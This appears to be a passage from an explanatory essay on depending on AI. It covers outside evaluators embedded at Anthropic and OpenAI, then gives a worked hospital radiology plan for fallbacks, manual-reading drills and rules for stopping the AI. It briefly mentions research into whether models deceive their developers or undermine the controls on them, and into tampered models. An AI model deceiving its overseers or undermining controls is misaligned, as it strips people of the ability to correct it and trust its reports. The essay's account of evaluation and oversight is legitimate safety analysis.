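Customers can rehearse fallbacks and negotiate contracts, but they can't see whether an operator has corrupted its model or lost the ability to monitor it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood, had already explained much of the Hugging Face attack after six days at OpenAI.

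Anthropic has gone further so far, announcing on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team this kind of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, privileged legal material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to the removals without revealing what was removed. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, so outside pressure may have helped.

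Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that is checking Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy, for its evaluation work and also runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

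OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models undermine the controls on them, and study whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

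These are serious organizations that ask useful questions, but they have much less access than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must also involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

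Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but if OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Zvi Mowshowitz describes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That check would have mattered in June, when OpenAI's staff saw a warning and let the tests continue.

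According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. Even so, American regulators had examiners inside the biggest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, so access alone evidently doesn't guarantee that somebody will see a problem and act on it.

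The companies give up some secrecy and staff time to work with evaluators, and these arrangements are too new for anyone to know how well they work. They also don't directly reduce dependence. If METR found that a model was dangerous, a customer with no fallback would know more about the risk but would be no more able to stop using the model.

### A plan for one hospital

Suppose a hospital takes 240 scans each weekday, 60 of them urgent. An AI system analyzes every scan, moves suspected emergencies to the front of the queue and drafts a report, which a radiologist (a doctor who specializes in reading scans) checks and signs. Each scan takes a radiologist ten minutes without the AI and four minutes with it, so a day's scans take 40 hours without it and 16 with it. The hospital has 18 hours of radiologists' time a day. These figures are invented, and a real hospital would have to measure its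 own.

Without the AI, the radiologists can read 108 scans a day. That covers all 60 urgent scans and 48 routine ones, and adds 132 routine scans to the backlog each day. If the hospital decides that no more than 400 routine scans should ever be waiting, the AI can be down for at most three working days, when the backlog will reach 396. Urgent patients need a much shorter limit, because a scan that shows bleeding in the brain can't sit unnoticed in an unsorted queue.

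| Time without the AI | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Radiologists read urgent scans first, in an order set by the doctors who requested them |
| 4 hours | Managers arrange overtime and warn clinics that routine results will be late |
| 1 day | Staff start the second supplier's system and check it on that day's scans |
| 3 days | The second system takes over the routine scans |

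The hospital has already tested the second system on 500 old scans with known diagnoses. That system comes from a different developer and runs on a computer in the hospital, so an internet failure won't stop it. But both systems get their scans from the same image store. If it fails, radiologists will have to read urgent scans on the scanners' own screens, and they should practise that too.

For the manual drill, each of the hospital's 12 radiologists reads 20 scans a month without seeing the AI's findings. The extra six minutes per scan add up to 24 hours a month, as much time as the AI saves in a day. The AI still analyzes these scans, and the radiologist compares its findings with their own before signing, so patients don't lose its help. Twice a year, managers also hide the AI's output for an afternoon without warning, while one doctor in another room checks it for emergencies the radiologists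 miss. The hospital counts its manual fallback as working only if the radiologists read every urgent scan within an hour. If they fail, it pays for an outside reading service until they pass.

The drill produces 2,880 independent readings a year. If none reveals a serious mistake by the AI, the hospital can be about 95% confident that such mistakes affect no more than roughly one scan in a thousand, as long as the supplier hasn't changed the model and the radiologists would have recognized the mistakes.

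The rule for stopping the AI is based on the mistakes radiologists find in everyday work. Suppose they normally find one serious AI mistake per thousand scans, or 1.2 a week. The hospital stops the AI if they find five or more in one week. Chance alone would cause that only about once every two and a half years. If the AI became five times as likely to make such mistakes, the rule would have about a 70% chance of stopping it in the first week. The hospital also stops the AI if the model changes without notice or if it gets a credible warning of tampering. If radiologists suddenly find fewer mistakes than usual, managers check the drill results before concluding that the AI has improved.

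Any radiologist on duty can stop the AI without asking a manager. A one-day stop leaves 132 scans waiting, which take about nine hours of overtime to clear once the AI is back. At £100 an hour, that costs £900. If a serious missed diagnosis costs £100,000, stopping for a day is worthwhile when it has about a 1% chance of preventing one. The threshold is somewhat higher in practice, because patients whose results are late may also come to harm.

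Restarting the AI is harder than stopping it, because somebody first has to find the cause of the problem and test the repaired AI on the 500 old scans. By the third day the queue will be near its limit and managers will want the AI back, but the rule requires them to use the second system instead.
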